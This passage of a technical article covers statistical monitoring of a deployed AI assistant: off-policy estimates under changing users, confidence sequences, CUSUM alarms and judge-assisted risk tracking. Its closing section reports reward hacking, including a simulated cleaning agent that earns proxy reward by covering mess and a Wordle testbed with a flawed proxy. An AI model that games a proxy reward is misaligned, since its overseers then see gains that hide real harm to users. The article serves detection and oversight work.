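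The backward estimate appears in both brackets with opposite signs, so any error in it moves reward from one part to the other and leaves the total unchanged. If the true value is 0.55 but the estimate is 0.59, the update appears to have lowered reward by 0.01 when it raised it by 0.03. With poor coverage, a self-normalised estimate moves towards 0.58, the current policy's own reward, and the developer would attribute the entire fall to the environment.

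The developer could also split the change in the other order, by comparing the two policies on March's users and then measuring how the current policy's value changed from March to June. This split uses the forward estimate, V_March(current), and can give different answers. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) gives an example with two image generators, DALL-E 2 and its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Users of DALL-E 3 wrote different prompts, and the researchers replayed both sets of prompts on both models. The new prompts accounted for a substantial share of the improvement on DALL-E 3 but helped DALL-E 2 less. Measuring the effect of the prompts on the old model therefore attributes less of the improvement to users and more to the model. For a monitor, comparing the policies on today's users is more useful, because a rollback would affect those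 users.

### What goes wrong when old and new logs are pooled

One month's log may be too small for a precise backward estimate, so the developer may want to add the records from March, April and May. But importance weights correct only for the difference between policies, not for changes in the environment. Even March's records, which each have a weight of 1 because the baseline produced them, estimate the baseline's value in March. Each weighted record estimates that value on the day it was logged, so the pooled average estimates the baseline's average value since March.

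Suppose the baseline's value fell steadily from 0.62 to 0.55. With equal numbers of records each day, the pooled estimate approaches 0.585. The update then appears to have lowered reward by 0.005, although it actually raised reward by 0.03.

*When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) derives a limit on the bias that a changing environment adds to an off-policy estimate. If a policy's value changes by at most k from one interaction to the next, a record from j interactions ago is out of date by at most jk. The bias of an average over t records is then at most k(t − 1)/2. This limit grows with the number of records, so more data can make the estimate worse.

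They propose two estimators that favour recent records. A sliding window uses only the latest τ records. Its bias is at most k(τ − 1)/2 and its variance is σ²/τ, where σ² is the variance of a single weighted reward. Exponential decay multiplies a record from j interactions ago by αʲ, with α slightly below 1. In a long log, its bias is at most kα/(1 − α) and its variance is σ²(1 − α)/(1 + α). The two methods have the same variance and bias bound when τ = (1 + α)/(1 − α), so an α of 0.9999 corresponds to a window of about 20,000 records.

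The window with the smallest expected squared error is roughly τ = (2σ²/k²)^(1/3). Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, the baseline's value falls by 0.07 over 90 days, and a single weighted reward has a standard deviation of 0.84, as in the running example.

| Window | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0004 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 13 days (the best choice) | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
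| 90 days | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.035 |

The developer could detect the update's gain of 0.03 with the 13-day window, but with either of the others, the typical error is about as large as the gain.

Jagerman and colleagues tested the estimators on listening records from LastFM and bookmarks from Delicious. They divided the users into ten groups with similar tastes and created an artificial user whose tastes changed from those of one group to those of the next. The table shows the estimators' mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

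| Estimator | LastFM: gradual change | Sudden change | No change | Delicious: gradual change | Sudden change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records equally | 6.03 | 7.79 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Sliding window | 1.71 | 3.04 | 1.66 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Exponential decay | 1.54 | 2.98 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Favouring recent records reduced the error by a factor of about two to four when tastes changed, even though some of the changes were sudden and sudden changes break the assumption behind the formulas. When tastes stayed the same, it increased the error by up to 40% on LastFM and roughly tripled it on Delicious. Jagerman and colleagues also tested versions that estimate k from the difference between recent and older averages, which undid part of this increase.

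However, they chose the window lengths and decay rates that gave the smallest errors against the true values, which a developer doesn't have. The best window was 10,000 records for one dataset and 50,000 for the other, so a developer can't rely on a setting chosen for another dataset.

### Using old records only for predictions

A sliding window still includes some old rewards, which can bias the estimate and make its error bars wrong. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using old records only to train a reward model. The method assumes that rewards change at known times and stay fixed in between. The reward model goes into the doubly robust formula, but the weighted corrections come only from the current period. If the reward model is out of date, the estimate becomes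 noisier but stays unbiased.

Their main method, the regression-assisted estimator, also updates the old model. It replaces each prediction r̂ with β₁ + β₂r̂ and fits the two coefficients to the current records by weighted least squares. Several earlier estimators are special cases:

| β₁ | β₂ | Resulting estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Plain importance sampling |
| 0 | 1 | Doubly robust |
| Fitted | 0 | Self-normalised |
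| Fitted | Fitted | Regression-assisted |

If stricter users lower every reward by 0.1 in the ten June records from the earlier example, the baseline's true value falls from 0.72 to 0.62, while a model trained on March's data still predicts 0.6 for short answers and 0.8 for full ones. The plain estimate is 0.805. The doubly robust estimate starts from 0.72 and adds a correction of −0.1 × 12.5 / 10 = −0.125, which gives 0.595. The correction is too large because the weights add up to 12.5 instead of 10. The regression gives β₁ = −0.1 and β₂ = 1, and so an estimate of 0.62. This is exact in this example because the average logged reward for each kind of answer equals the true one.

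Fitting the coefficients adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that the usual 95% interval becomes accurate as the log grows. They tested this with film ratings from about 2,000 MovieLens users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. The regression-assisted intervals contained the true value as often as they should and were narrower than those of the other methods that achieved this. Sliding-window intervals missed the true value too often, even when the window included only one earlier period. But a random policy had chosen the logged actions, so the log covered the possible actions much better than an assistant's log normally would.

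The assistant's developer knows when each update went out but not when users changed, so it could treat every week as a separate period. A wrong boundary between earlier weeks would only make the reward model's predictions worse. A change in the middle of the current week would be a bigger problem, because the estimate would average over the users before and after the change.

### Seasonal changes

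Some environmental changes are temporary. If many offices prepare their budgets in June, the assistant will receive harder spreadsheets that month, and reward may recover in July without any action. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* introduces a method called OPFV, which uses such patterns to estimate a policy's value at a future time t′. The developer chooses a time feature φ, such as the day of the week or the season, and the method adds a second weight to the corrections in the doubly robust formula:

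1 / p(φ(t′)) if the record has the same time feature as t′, and 0 otherwise

Here p(φ(t′)) is the share of logged records with that feature. To estimate a policy's value on a Monday, for example, the estimator gives each Monday record a weight of 7 and all others a weight of 0. The reward model also takes the date as an input so it can predict other changes over time. The estimate is biased only if rewards differ between logged Mondays and the target Monday in ways the model fails to predict. A finer time feature reduces this bias but leaves fewer records for the corrections.

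In a simulation with eight seasons a year, the researchers used 1,000 records from the first year to estimate a policy's value in the second. OPFV followed the seasonal changes better than methods that ignore them. When the seasons accounted for 20% or less of the expected reward, all the methods performed about equally.

The researchers also used the method to train policies on a month of data from Kuaishou, a video-sharing app, and tested them on the following month. The best version reached an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best existing method. This is weak evidence that the method would work as a monitor, because the standard deviations across ten runs were 0.63 and 0.31 respectively, the test values were off-policy estimates, and the experiment measured how well the method trains policies rather than how accurately it evaluates them.

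A monitor has June's logs, so it doesn't need to forecast June's value. It could use seasonal estimates to judge whether an environment part of −0.07 is normal for the time of year. That requires logs from at least one earlier June, and a policy from a year ago may differ so much from the baseline that its logs cover the baseline poorly.

### Keeping a share of traffic on the baseline

The main alternative is the permanent A/B test described earlier, in which a small random share of traffic stays on the baseline. It measures V_June(baseline) directly, without importance weights or assumptions about how the environment changes.

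Whether a baseline share harms users depends on which policy is better. If the baseline earns 0.55 and the current policy 0.58, a 5% share lowers the product's average reward by 0.0015. If the baseline earns 0.63, the share raises the average. The expense of running and maintaining a second model is probably the larger drawback. The backward estimate avoids both drawbacks, and the developer can calculate it for past months if the logs contain the necessary probabilities. A baseline share only provides data from the time it is set up.

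The table compares precision and delay for an assistant that handles 100,000 requests in 30 days and whose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. The backward estimates use the other 95% of the traffic.

| Method | Equivalent number of baseline rewards | Standard error after 30 days | Days to reach a standard error of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of traffic on the baseline | 5,000 | 0.003 | 10 |
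| Backward estimate, ESS share 50% | 47,500 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Backward estimate, ESS share 5% | 4,750 | 0.003 | 10 |
| Backward estimate, ESS share 0.8% | 760 | 0.007 | 63 |

The backward estimate is more precise when its ESS share is above roughly 5%, the share of traffic given to the baseline. Weights for coarse choices, such as whether to give a short or full answer, can meet this condition, but weights for whole responses of several hundred tokens usually can't.

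A developer can combine both methods in one estimate by weighting all the records by their probability under the mixture of the two policies, as described earlier. The developer can also keep them separate and use the baseline share to check the backward estimate. With an ESS share of 5%, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.004 after a month. A gap of more than about 0.008 would suggest wrong probabilities or missing coverage, and the developer should then trust the direct measurement. This check requires a new random draw for each task or each day, because people who always get the baseline may develop different habits from everyone else.

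### Users who adapt to the current policy

The backward estimate takes June's requests as given, but by June users have had weeks to adapt to the current policy. If that policy handles long tasks well, they may send longer tasks, on which the baseline does badly. The backward estimate would then be lower than what the baseline would have earned if it had stayed in service.

Users adapt to other systems in similar ways. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a lab experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what researchers told them about a music recommender's algorithm. Some tried to help the algorithm, while others tried to hide information from it. An assistant's users might likewise give ratings to steer later answers, which would change the reward for identical responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous,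 Chandak and colleagues, 2020) mentions "recommendation fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to adverts and promotional emails that come too often.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that earns 8 for walking and 10 for running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers later rewards for both. Suppose the baseline always walks, the current policy always runs, and wear has reduced all rewards by 30%. The current policy now earns 7, and the baseline would earn 5.6 with the same worn motors. The update caused this wear, and a robot that had kept walking would still earn 8. But the policy part is 7 − 5.6 = +1.4 and the environment part is 5.6 − 8 = −2.4, so the update seems to have helped in a worsening environment.

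Chandak and colleagues propose a method called OPEN for changes like this. It assumes that the environment changes in a consistent way, so that a policy's present performance is enough to predict its next performance, whichever policy runs in between. The method has four steps:

1. Use importance weights to estimate what the target policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. Smooth these noisy estimates by predicting each one from the one before. Without this step, the noise would make the learned trend too weak, however much data there was.
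3. Learn how performance changes from one episode to the next. Each pair of episodes gets the product of its two importance weights, because the target policy would have acted differently in the second episode and would also have caused different wear in the first.
4. Apply the learned trend repeatedly to forecast the target policy's future performance.

OPEN was tested in four simulations, including one of a car whose engine weakened with hard use and one of air ambulances that became slower with use. Its forecasts were generally less biased than those of methods that ignored the changes or treated them all as external, but they sometimes had high variance when the environment changed quickly.

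OPEN is hard to apply to an assistant because a user's habits form over many conversations. A single episode would have to include weeks of responses, and the product of their importance weights would be far too variable.

Experiments can measure adaptation without such weights. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied users who learn to ignore or notice search adverts. Google gives one group of users a new system for months. Each day, it also gives the new system to a fresh random sample of people who normally get the old one. Both groups see the same system that day, so any difference in their behaviour comes from what they saw before.

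In ten such studies, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind this work, reports that the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked determined the direction. The effects were large enough to influence the product, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

The assistant's developer could reverse this design by keeping one group on the baseline from March on and giving the baseline to a random sample of other users for one day at a time. Suppose these were the rewards in June:

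| Users' usual policy | Policy today | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 0.58 |
| Current | Baseline | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.60 |

The fall from 0.62 to 0.58 now has three parts. The update's immediate effect is 0.58 − 0.55 = +0.03, the effect of changed habits is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, and other changes account for 0.60 − 0.62 = −0.02. The update has therefore lowered reward by 0.02 overall, even though a correct backward estimate of 0.55 makes the update look beneficial. After a rollback, reward would first drop to 0.55 and then rise towards 0.60 if users returned to their old habits.

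Google's studies usually took about three months, while the assistant's developer releases an update every few weeks. Hohnhold and colleagues used completed studies to build models that predict long-term effects, so that later decisions didn't have to wait for a new study. But each study gave these models only one observation, so the assistant's developer would have to run several long studies first. User adaptation affects the backward estimate least just after an update, because users have had little time to adapt.

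A group that stays on the baseline for months also becomes less representative. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses survivorship bias, which would arise here if dissatisfied users left and the remaining ones made the baseline look better than it was. People in the baseline group may also start using prompts that their colleagues found to work well with the current policy, and the experiment will then underestimate how much the update has changed users' behaviour.

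## Turning estimates into an alarm

Whether the developer uses a backward estimate or keeps some users on the baseline, the monitor produces a new comparison of the two policies every day. Most of the daily variation is noise, so the developer needs a rule for when a difference is large enough to raise an alarm. The rule has to catch a real fall soon, but also raise few false alarms over the months when nothing is wrong.

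### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Suppose the developer calculates a one-sided 95% confidence bound from each day's records and raises an alarm whenever the bound indicates that the current policy is worse than the baseline. If the policies are equally good, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over k days of independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 30% after a week, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. If the developer instead recalculates the bound each day from all the records so far, the chance rises more slowly because successive bounds share data, but it still approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

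It is easy to underestimate how the chance of an error grows over repeated tests. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed an algorithm that repeatedly tests and improves a policy. The paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of an error over k rounds, where δ is the error rate of one test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. At δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

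*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates weekly checks on an AI assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations. The team wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 30%. Each week a judge model scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The true rate never changes, but separate weekly intervals raise false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. A monitor designed for repeated checks raises no false alarms.

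### A lower bound for one fixed sample size

To show that the current policy is worse, the developer needs a lower bound on what the baseline would earn. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for any average of n independent values between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true value ≥ average − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For an off-policy estimate, b is the largest possible weighted reward, which can be enormous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from a simplified mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. Over 100,000 logged episodes of up to 20 steps, the weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

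Their solution is to cap every weighted reward at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. If s is the standard deviation of the capped values, the bound is

true value ≥ capped average − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A low cap removes too much reward, and a high one makes the last term large. The developer must choose the cap, c, using records that don't go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose it and the rest to calculate the bound. In the mountain-car example the best cap was about 100.

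| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped values | 0.154 |

In the earlier examples, capping made the baseline look worse than it was. In this bound, the same bias can cause a missed alarm but not a false one.

In the running example, the baseline's value is 0.72 and the current policy's is 0.64. If the log reproduced the true averages exactly, 1,000 records would give a lower bound of 0.62 for the baseline, which is too low for an alarm, and 10,000 would give 0.69, which would trigger one. But the developer must choose the number of records in advance, because recalculating the bound every day until it exceeds 0.64 would bring back the false alarms.

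### Betting against a hypothesis

A confidence sequence remains valid however often the developer looks at it. Karampatziakis and colleagues construct one for off-policy estimates by imagining a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, here that the baseline's value is v. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each record multiplies it by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v)

The gambler chooses the bets λ₁ and λ₂ before seeing the record and keeps them small enough that wealth cannot become negative. The average weight is 1, so the first bet gains nothing on average. If the hypothesis is true, wr averages v and the second bet gains nothing on average either, so the game is fair.

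Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start a fair game with 1 and stop if they reach 20. Their total wealth stays at 1,000 on average, so on average no more than 50 of them can reach 20, however long they play. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which says that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The developer can therefore reject v as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true value. At any time, the confidence sequence contains the values of v that the developer has not yet rejected.

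In the running example, suppose the hypothesis is that the baseline earns only 0.64. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.1, each short answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.64) = 0.966, and each full answer multiplies it by 1 + 0.1 × (2.4 − 0.64) = 1.176. Short answers make up 80% of the log, so wealth typically reaches 20 after about 630 records.

The bet on the weights gains nothing on average, but it can cancel noise. With λ₁ = −0.168 and λ₂ = 0.2, both kinds of answer multiply the wealth by 1.016, so it reaches 20 after 189 records. The bet against the weights wins when the log by chance has too few full answers and loses when it has too many. The benefit would be smaller with real rewards, which vary even among answers of the same kind. Karampatziakis and colleagues found in simulations that betting on both quantities gave narrower intervals than betting only on the weighted reward.

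Poor bets delay a rejection but don't cause false rejections. The researchers' algorithm sets each bet from the earlier records and never risks more than half the wealth on one outcome. It processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds. A slightly more precise version that optimised the bets separately for 200 values of v took almost three hours.

A reward model can reduce the noise further. In one experiment, it greatly improved the lower bound but made the upper bound somewhat worse. Splitting the initial wealth equally between a gambler who uses the model and one who doesn't made each bound nearly as good as the better of the two gamblers' bounds.

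### Gated deployment and its reverse

Karampatziakis and colleagues designed their method for a procedure they call gated deployment. A new policy waits while the old one keeps running, and replaces it only when the old policy's log shows that the new one is better. To test the difference between the two values directly, they change the multiplier to

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − r − v)

where v is now the target policy's value minus the logging policy's. The new policy goes live once the gambler has rejected every difference of zero or less. If the gambler instead rejects every positive difference, the developer discards it.

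The test used images of handwritten digits. Each policy guessed the digit and earned 1 if it was right. The logging policy picked every digit with a probability of at least 1%, so no weight could exceed 100. The new policy's average reward was about 0.17 higher. With a permitted error of 1%, the confidence sequence needed 657 records, averaged over five runs, to show that the new policy was better. An A/B test with its own confidence sequence needed 440, half of them from each policy. The A/B test was faster because its rewards are not weighted, but it would have exposed users to the new policy even if that policy had been worse.

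A monitor could reverse the procedure, using the current policy as the logging policy and the baseline as the target. It would raise an alarm once it had rejected every difference of zero or less, or every difference below a tolerance such as 0.02. This is a proposal, and the experiment does not show how well it would work for small differences. The number of records needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so at the same noise level, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 47,000 records instead of 657.

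### Changing policies, users and weights

The reversed procedure also assumes that the logging policy, the users and the rewards stay the same, which is unlikely over several months. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes these assumptions and allows weights with no known upper limit.

They use a clinical trial to explain the problem with large weights. Most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are therefore 5, but a few can be 1,000. A bound that depends on the largest possible weight would be very wide because of patients who hardly ever appear in the data. Their bounds instead depend on the variance of the observed weighted rewards.

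The method requires the following:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The logging policy can change at any time, but only in response to earlier records, and its probabilities must be known.
- The logging policy covers the target policy's actions, which rules out greedy decoding.
- Requests and rewards can change over time and depend on earlier requests, but not on earlier responses or rewards.

Users who adapt to the assistant violate the last condition. Even so, the confidence sequence still covers the reward the baseline would receive given everything that has happened so far, and the backward estimate measures only that reward.

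The extra protection makes the bounds wider. With 100,000 records in the running example, an ordinary one-sided 95% bound lies 0.004 below the estimate, and the fixed-sample bound of Thomas and colleagues lies about 0.007 below it. The simplest formula that Waudby-Smith and colleagues give for changing values is the only one of the three that permits daily checks, and its bound lies about 0.012 below the estimate.

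A developer may also want to compare the current policy with several earlier versions at once. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, divides the permitted error equally among m policies and drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. In simulations, stopping early reduced the number of records needed by about 20% when the best policy's lead was 25% larger than planned for, and by about 60% to 80% when it was two to three times as large as planned for. Applied to an experiment with 15,292 social media users and eight policies for reducing misinformation, the method ruled out two policies after about 1,000 users but never separated the best three. It assumes that each policy's value stays constant, so it is best suited to monitoring over short periods.

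### Human reviews and judge scores

Many of the most important outcomes, such as whether an answer contains a false claim, require human review, and people can review only a small share of conversations. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation, which the monitor in glide's tutorial uses. Risk here means average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, for example the share of conversations with a hallucination.

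For each period, the method calculates

risk = η · (judge's average on unreviewed conversations) + (reviewers' average) − η · (judge's average on reviewed conversations)

Suppose η is 1 and the judge finds hallucinations in 30 of 80 unreviewed conversations, a share of 0.375. In the 20 reviewed conversations, the judge finds hallucinations in 8 and the reviewers find them in 6, so the judge overstates the rate by 0.10. Subtracting this from 0.375 gives a corrected estimate of 0.275. The doubly robust estimator has the same structure.

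The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the developer selects the reviewed conversations at random and sets η using only data from earlier periods. Reviewing only the conversations that users complained about would break the first condition. A bad judge adds noise, which a lower η reduces.

The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average risk since launch exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates. The method extends the one in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), which uses only labelled data. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning system should ignore changes in the data that leave performance intact, because a warning may lead to costly retraining.

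### Why a running average hides a late fall

When values change over time, both the off-policy confidence sequence and the risk monitor cover their average since monitoring began. Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain their choice of this running average with a simulation in which the value changed abruptly after 1,000 records. Their method for constant values stopped covering the true value, while their method for the running average remained valid.

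A valid interval for the running average can still be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose reward is 0.60 for 10,000 interactions and then falls to 0.50. After 1,000 more interactions, the average is

(10,000 × 0.60 + 1,000 × 0.50) / 11,000 = 0.591

The average has moved by only 0.009, although reward has fallen by 0.10. The monitor reacts more slowly the longer the assistant has worked well. Here the average needs 2,500 interactions at the lower level to move by 0.02, but it would need 25,000 if the good period had lasted 100,000 interactions.

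The second simulation in glide's tutorial shows the same delay. The hallucination rate stays at 28% for 15 weeks and then climbs steadily to 63%. According to the tutorial's code, the rate passes the 30% threshold in week 18, but the average since launch doesn't pass it until week 25. The monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the current rate is already about 55%. Its confidence level is only 70%, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further.

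### Windows, CUSUM and restarted bets

A sliding window solves part of the problem. In the example above, an average over the latest 2,000 interactions would have moved by 0.05 instead of 0.009. But checking a new window every day raises the risk of false alarms, as any repeated test does, so the threshold has to account for the number of checks.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that in effect chooses the window itself. Let dₜ be the estimated value of the baseline minus that of the current policy on day t. Each day the developer updates

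Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − m)

and raises an alarm if Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance m is usually half the smallest difference worth detecting. With m = 0.04, daily differences of 0.01, −0.02, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.10 give sums of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.13. Good days can't push the sum below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the alarm.

The threshold determines the balance between false alarms and delay. The table is for an assistant with the running example's two policies but only 100 requests a day, which gives each daily difference a standard error of 0.076. Its values are calculated for independent, normally distributed daily estimates and a difference that jumps from 0 to 0.08.

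| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | at least 10 days | about 4 days |
| 0.33 | at least 100 days | about 8 days |
| 0.50 | at least 1,000 days | about 12 days |

In this example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about four days of delay. But if the real difference were only 0.03, the sum would tend to shrink, because 0.03 is below the daily allowance. Large importance weights would make the daily estimates far from normally distributed, and the first column would then be unreliable.

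Newer sequential change detectors avoid assuming normality by restarting the betting process. A new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins every day, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches A. As long as the baseline is no better than the current policy, each gambler's wealth averages at most 1, so the total grows by at most 1 a day on average and the average time to a false alarm is at least A days. After a fall, the gamblers who joined most recently have lost no money during the good period, so their wealth grows quickly.

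This guarantee is weaker than that of a confidence sequence, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor that reacts as fast to a fall in the hundredth week as to one in the first can't keep that chance at 5% forever, so the developer has to decide how often false alarms are tolerable.

### Testing the current policy's own rewards

CUSUM usually assumes independent observations, but rewards within an episode depend on each other, and some moments are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor's test uses this pattern and needs only the current policy's own rewards.

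The test adds up the rewards at different moments, weighting them by the inverse of their covariance matrix. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both fall by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2, with a standard deviation of about 10. With the test's weights of 1 and 0.01, the sum falls by 1.01 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the fall is five times as large relative to the noise. If rewards follow a normal distribution and all fall by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the fall. A second version of the test is designed to detect falls that affect only part of the episode.

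To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor simulate the monitor on old data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from a reference set recorded while the agent worked well, so that the dependence within each episode remains intact.
2. Run every planned check on this artificial sequence and keep the smallest p-value, which is the most alarming result.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the sequences would trigger it.

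Tests of the method used three simulated control tasks, with 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes for each task and 10 to 40 checks per episode. Each check covered both a short window of 3 or 5 episodes and a long one of 30 or 50. The false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

When the researchers raised the penalty for using force, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the average reward missed it in the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled. The short window detected large changes quickly, but only the long window detected small ones. The weighting failed when the pendulum was made longer, because the rewards with the largest weights rose slightly while others fell. Running the new test alongside two standard ones solved this and slowed detection only slightly.

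A busy product would need a lower false-alarm rate. At 1,000 episodes a day, a 5% chance per 50 episodes means about one false alarm a day. The developer would have to simulate months of monitoring instead of 50 episodes, and the reference episodes would have to include normal daily and weekly variation. The test also assumes a fixed policy, so it could serve as a fast first warning between updates. After a warning, the developer would use the backward estimate to look for the cause.

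### How many records a small fall requires

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall of 0.02 in a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test has a one-sided error of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time. With a single planned check against a known reference value, it needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 3,900

direct observations. For an off-policy estimate, the developer divides this by the ESS share, so a share of 10% requires about 39,000 records.

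| Fall to detect | Direct observations | Records at an ESS share of 10% | At 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 620 | 6,200 | 77,000 |
| 0.02 | 3,900 | 39,000 | 480,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 155,000 | 1.9 million |

Continuous monitoring doesn't necessarily take much longer on average. A gambler who knew the size of the fall in advance would reach a wealth of 20 after about 3,700 direct observations. A real monitor must estimate the right bet from the data, which takes more records, but it can stop early if the fall is larger than expected.

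With 1,000 requests a day and an ESS share of 10%, the monitor would need about 39 days to detect a drop of 0.02. Detecting it by keeping 5% of users on the baseline would take about twice as long, because that would provide only 50 baseline rewards a day. This developer releases an update every few weeks, so it would probably replace the current policy before either method had enough data. The off-policy monitor would detect a drop of 0.05 in about six days, soon enough for the developer to act.

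## What the estimates can and cannot show about reward hacking

These alarms detect a fall in whichever reward the developer feeds into them. If the developer uses only the proxy reward, the alarms miss reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true outcome gets worse. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define a single update as reward hacking if the new policy has a higher value than the old one under the training reward but a lower value under the intended reward.

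Suppose the assistant's users now prefer short answers. A month after each repair, someone scores from 0 to 1 how well the spreadsheet still works. This score is the true outcome, and the scores used here are illustrative. As before, the baseline gives short answers 40% of the time and the current policy 80%.

| | Short answers | Full answers | Baseline policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
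| Proxy reward | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| True outcome | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

A monitor that estimates only the proxy reward would show an improvement of 0.08, although the true outcome has dropped by 0.08. A more accurate estimator wouldn't help, because the proxy estimates of 0.68 and 0.76 are already correct.

The same importance weights work for any quantity in the log. Short answers have a weight of 0.5 and full answers a weight of 3, so the baseline's true outcome is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.62. If the log holds the true outcome for 2,000 randomly chosen requests and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect the drop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, similarly recommends that developers log real task metrics separately from the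 training reward.

| Proxy reward | True outcome | What happened | Report from a proxy-only monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improvement | Improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | Improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Degradation | Decline |
| Falls | Rises | The proxy penalises good behaviour | Decline |

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a very small example in which two simulated cleaning agents each reached a proxy reward of 23. One used its "cover" action twice and delivered nothing, for a true reward of 0. The other never used that action and earned a true reward of 2.

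Choosing a better proxy reduces the risk but rarely removes it. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), Skalse and colleagues proved that every proxy can be hacked except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. Their proof shows that a harmful policy with a high proxy reward exists, but it does not show that training will find it.

### A Wordle experiment with a known true outcome

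*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, tests whether logs alone can reveal a hacked policy. In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right position, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The player was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It was limited to a list of 156 words, so the researcher could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

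The true score was higher for games solved in fewer turns. The proxy score gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. The proxy was flawed but plausible, since a competent policy earned 1.72 times as much as random guessing, and the proxy's correlation with the true score was 0.67. The researcher rejected another proxy that counted only yellow tiles, which had a correlation of −0.16.

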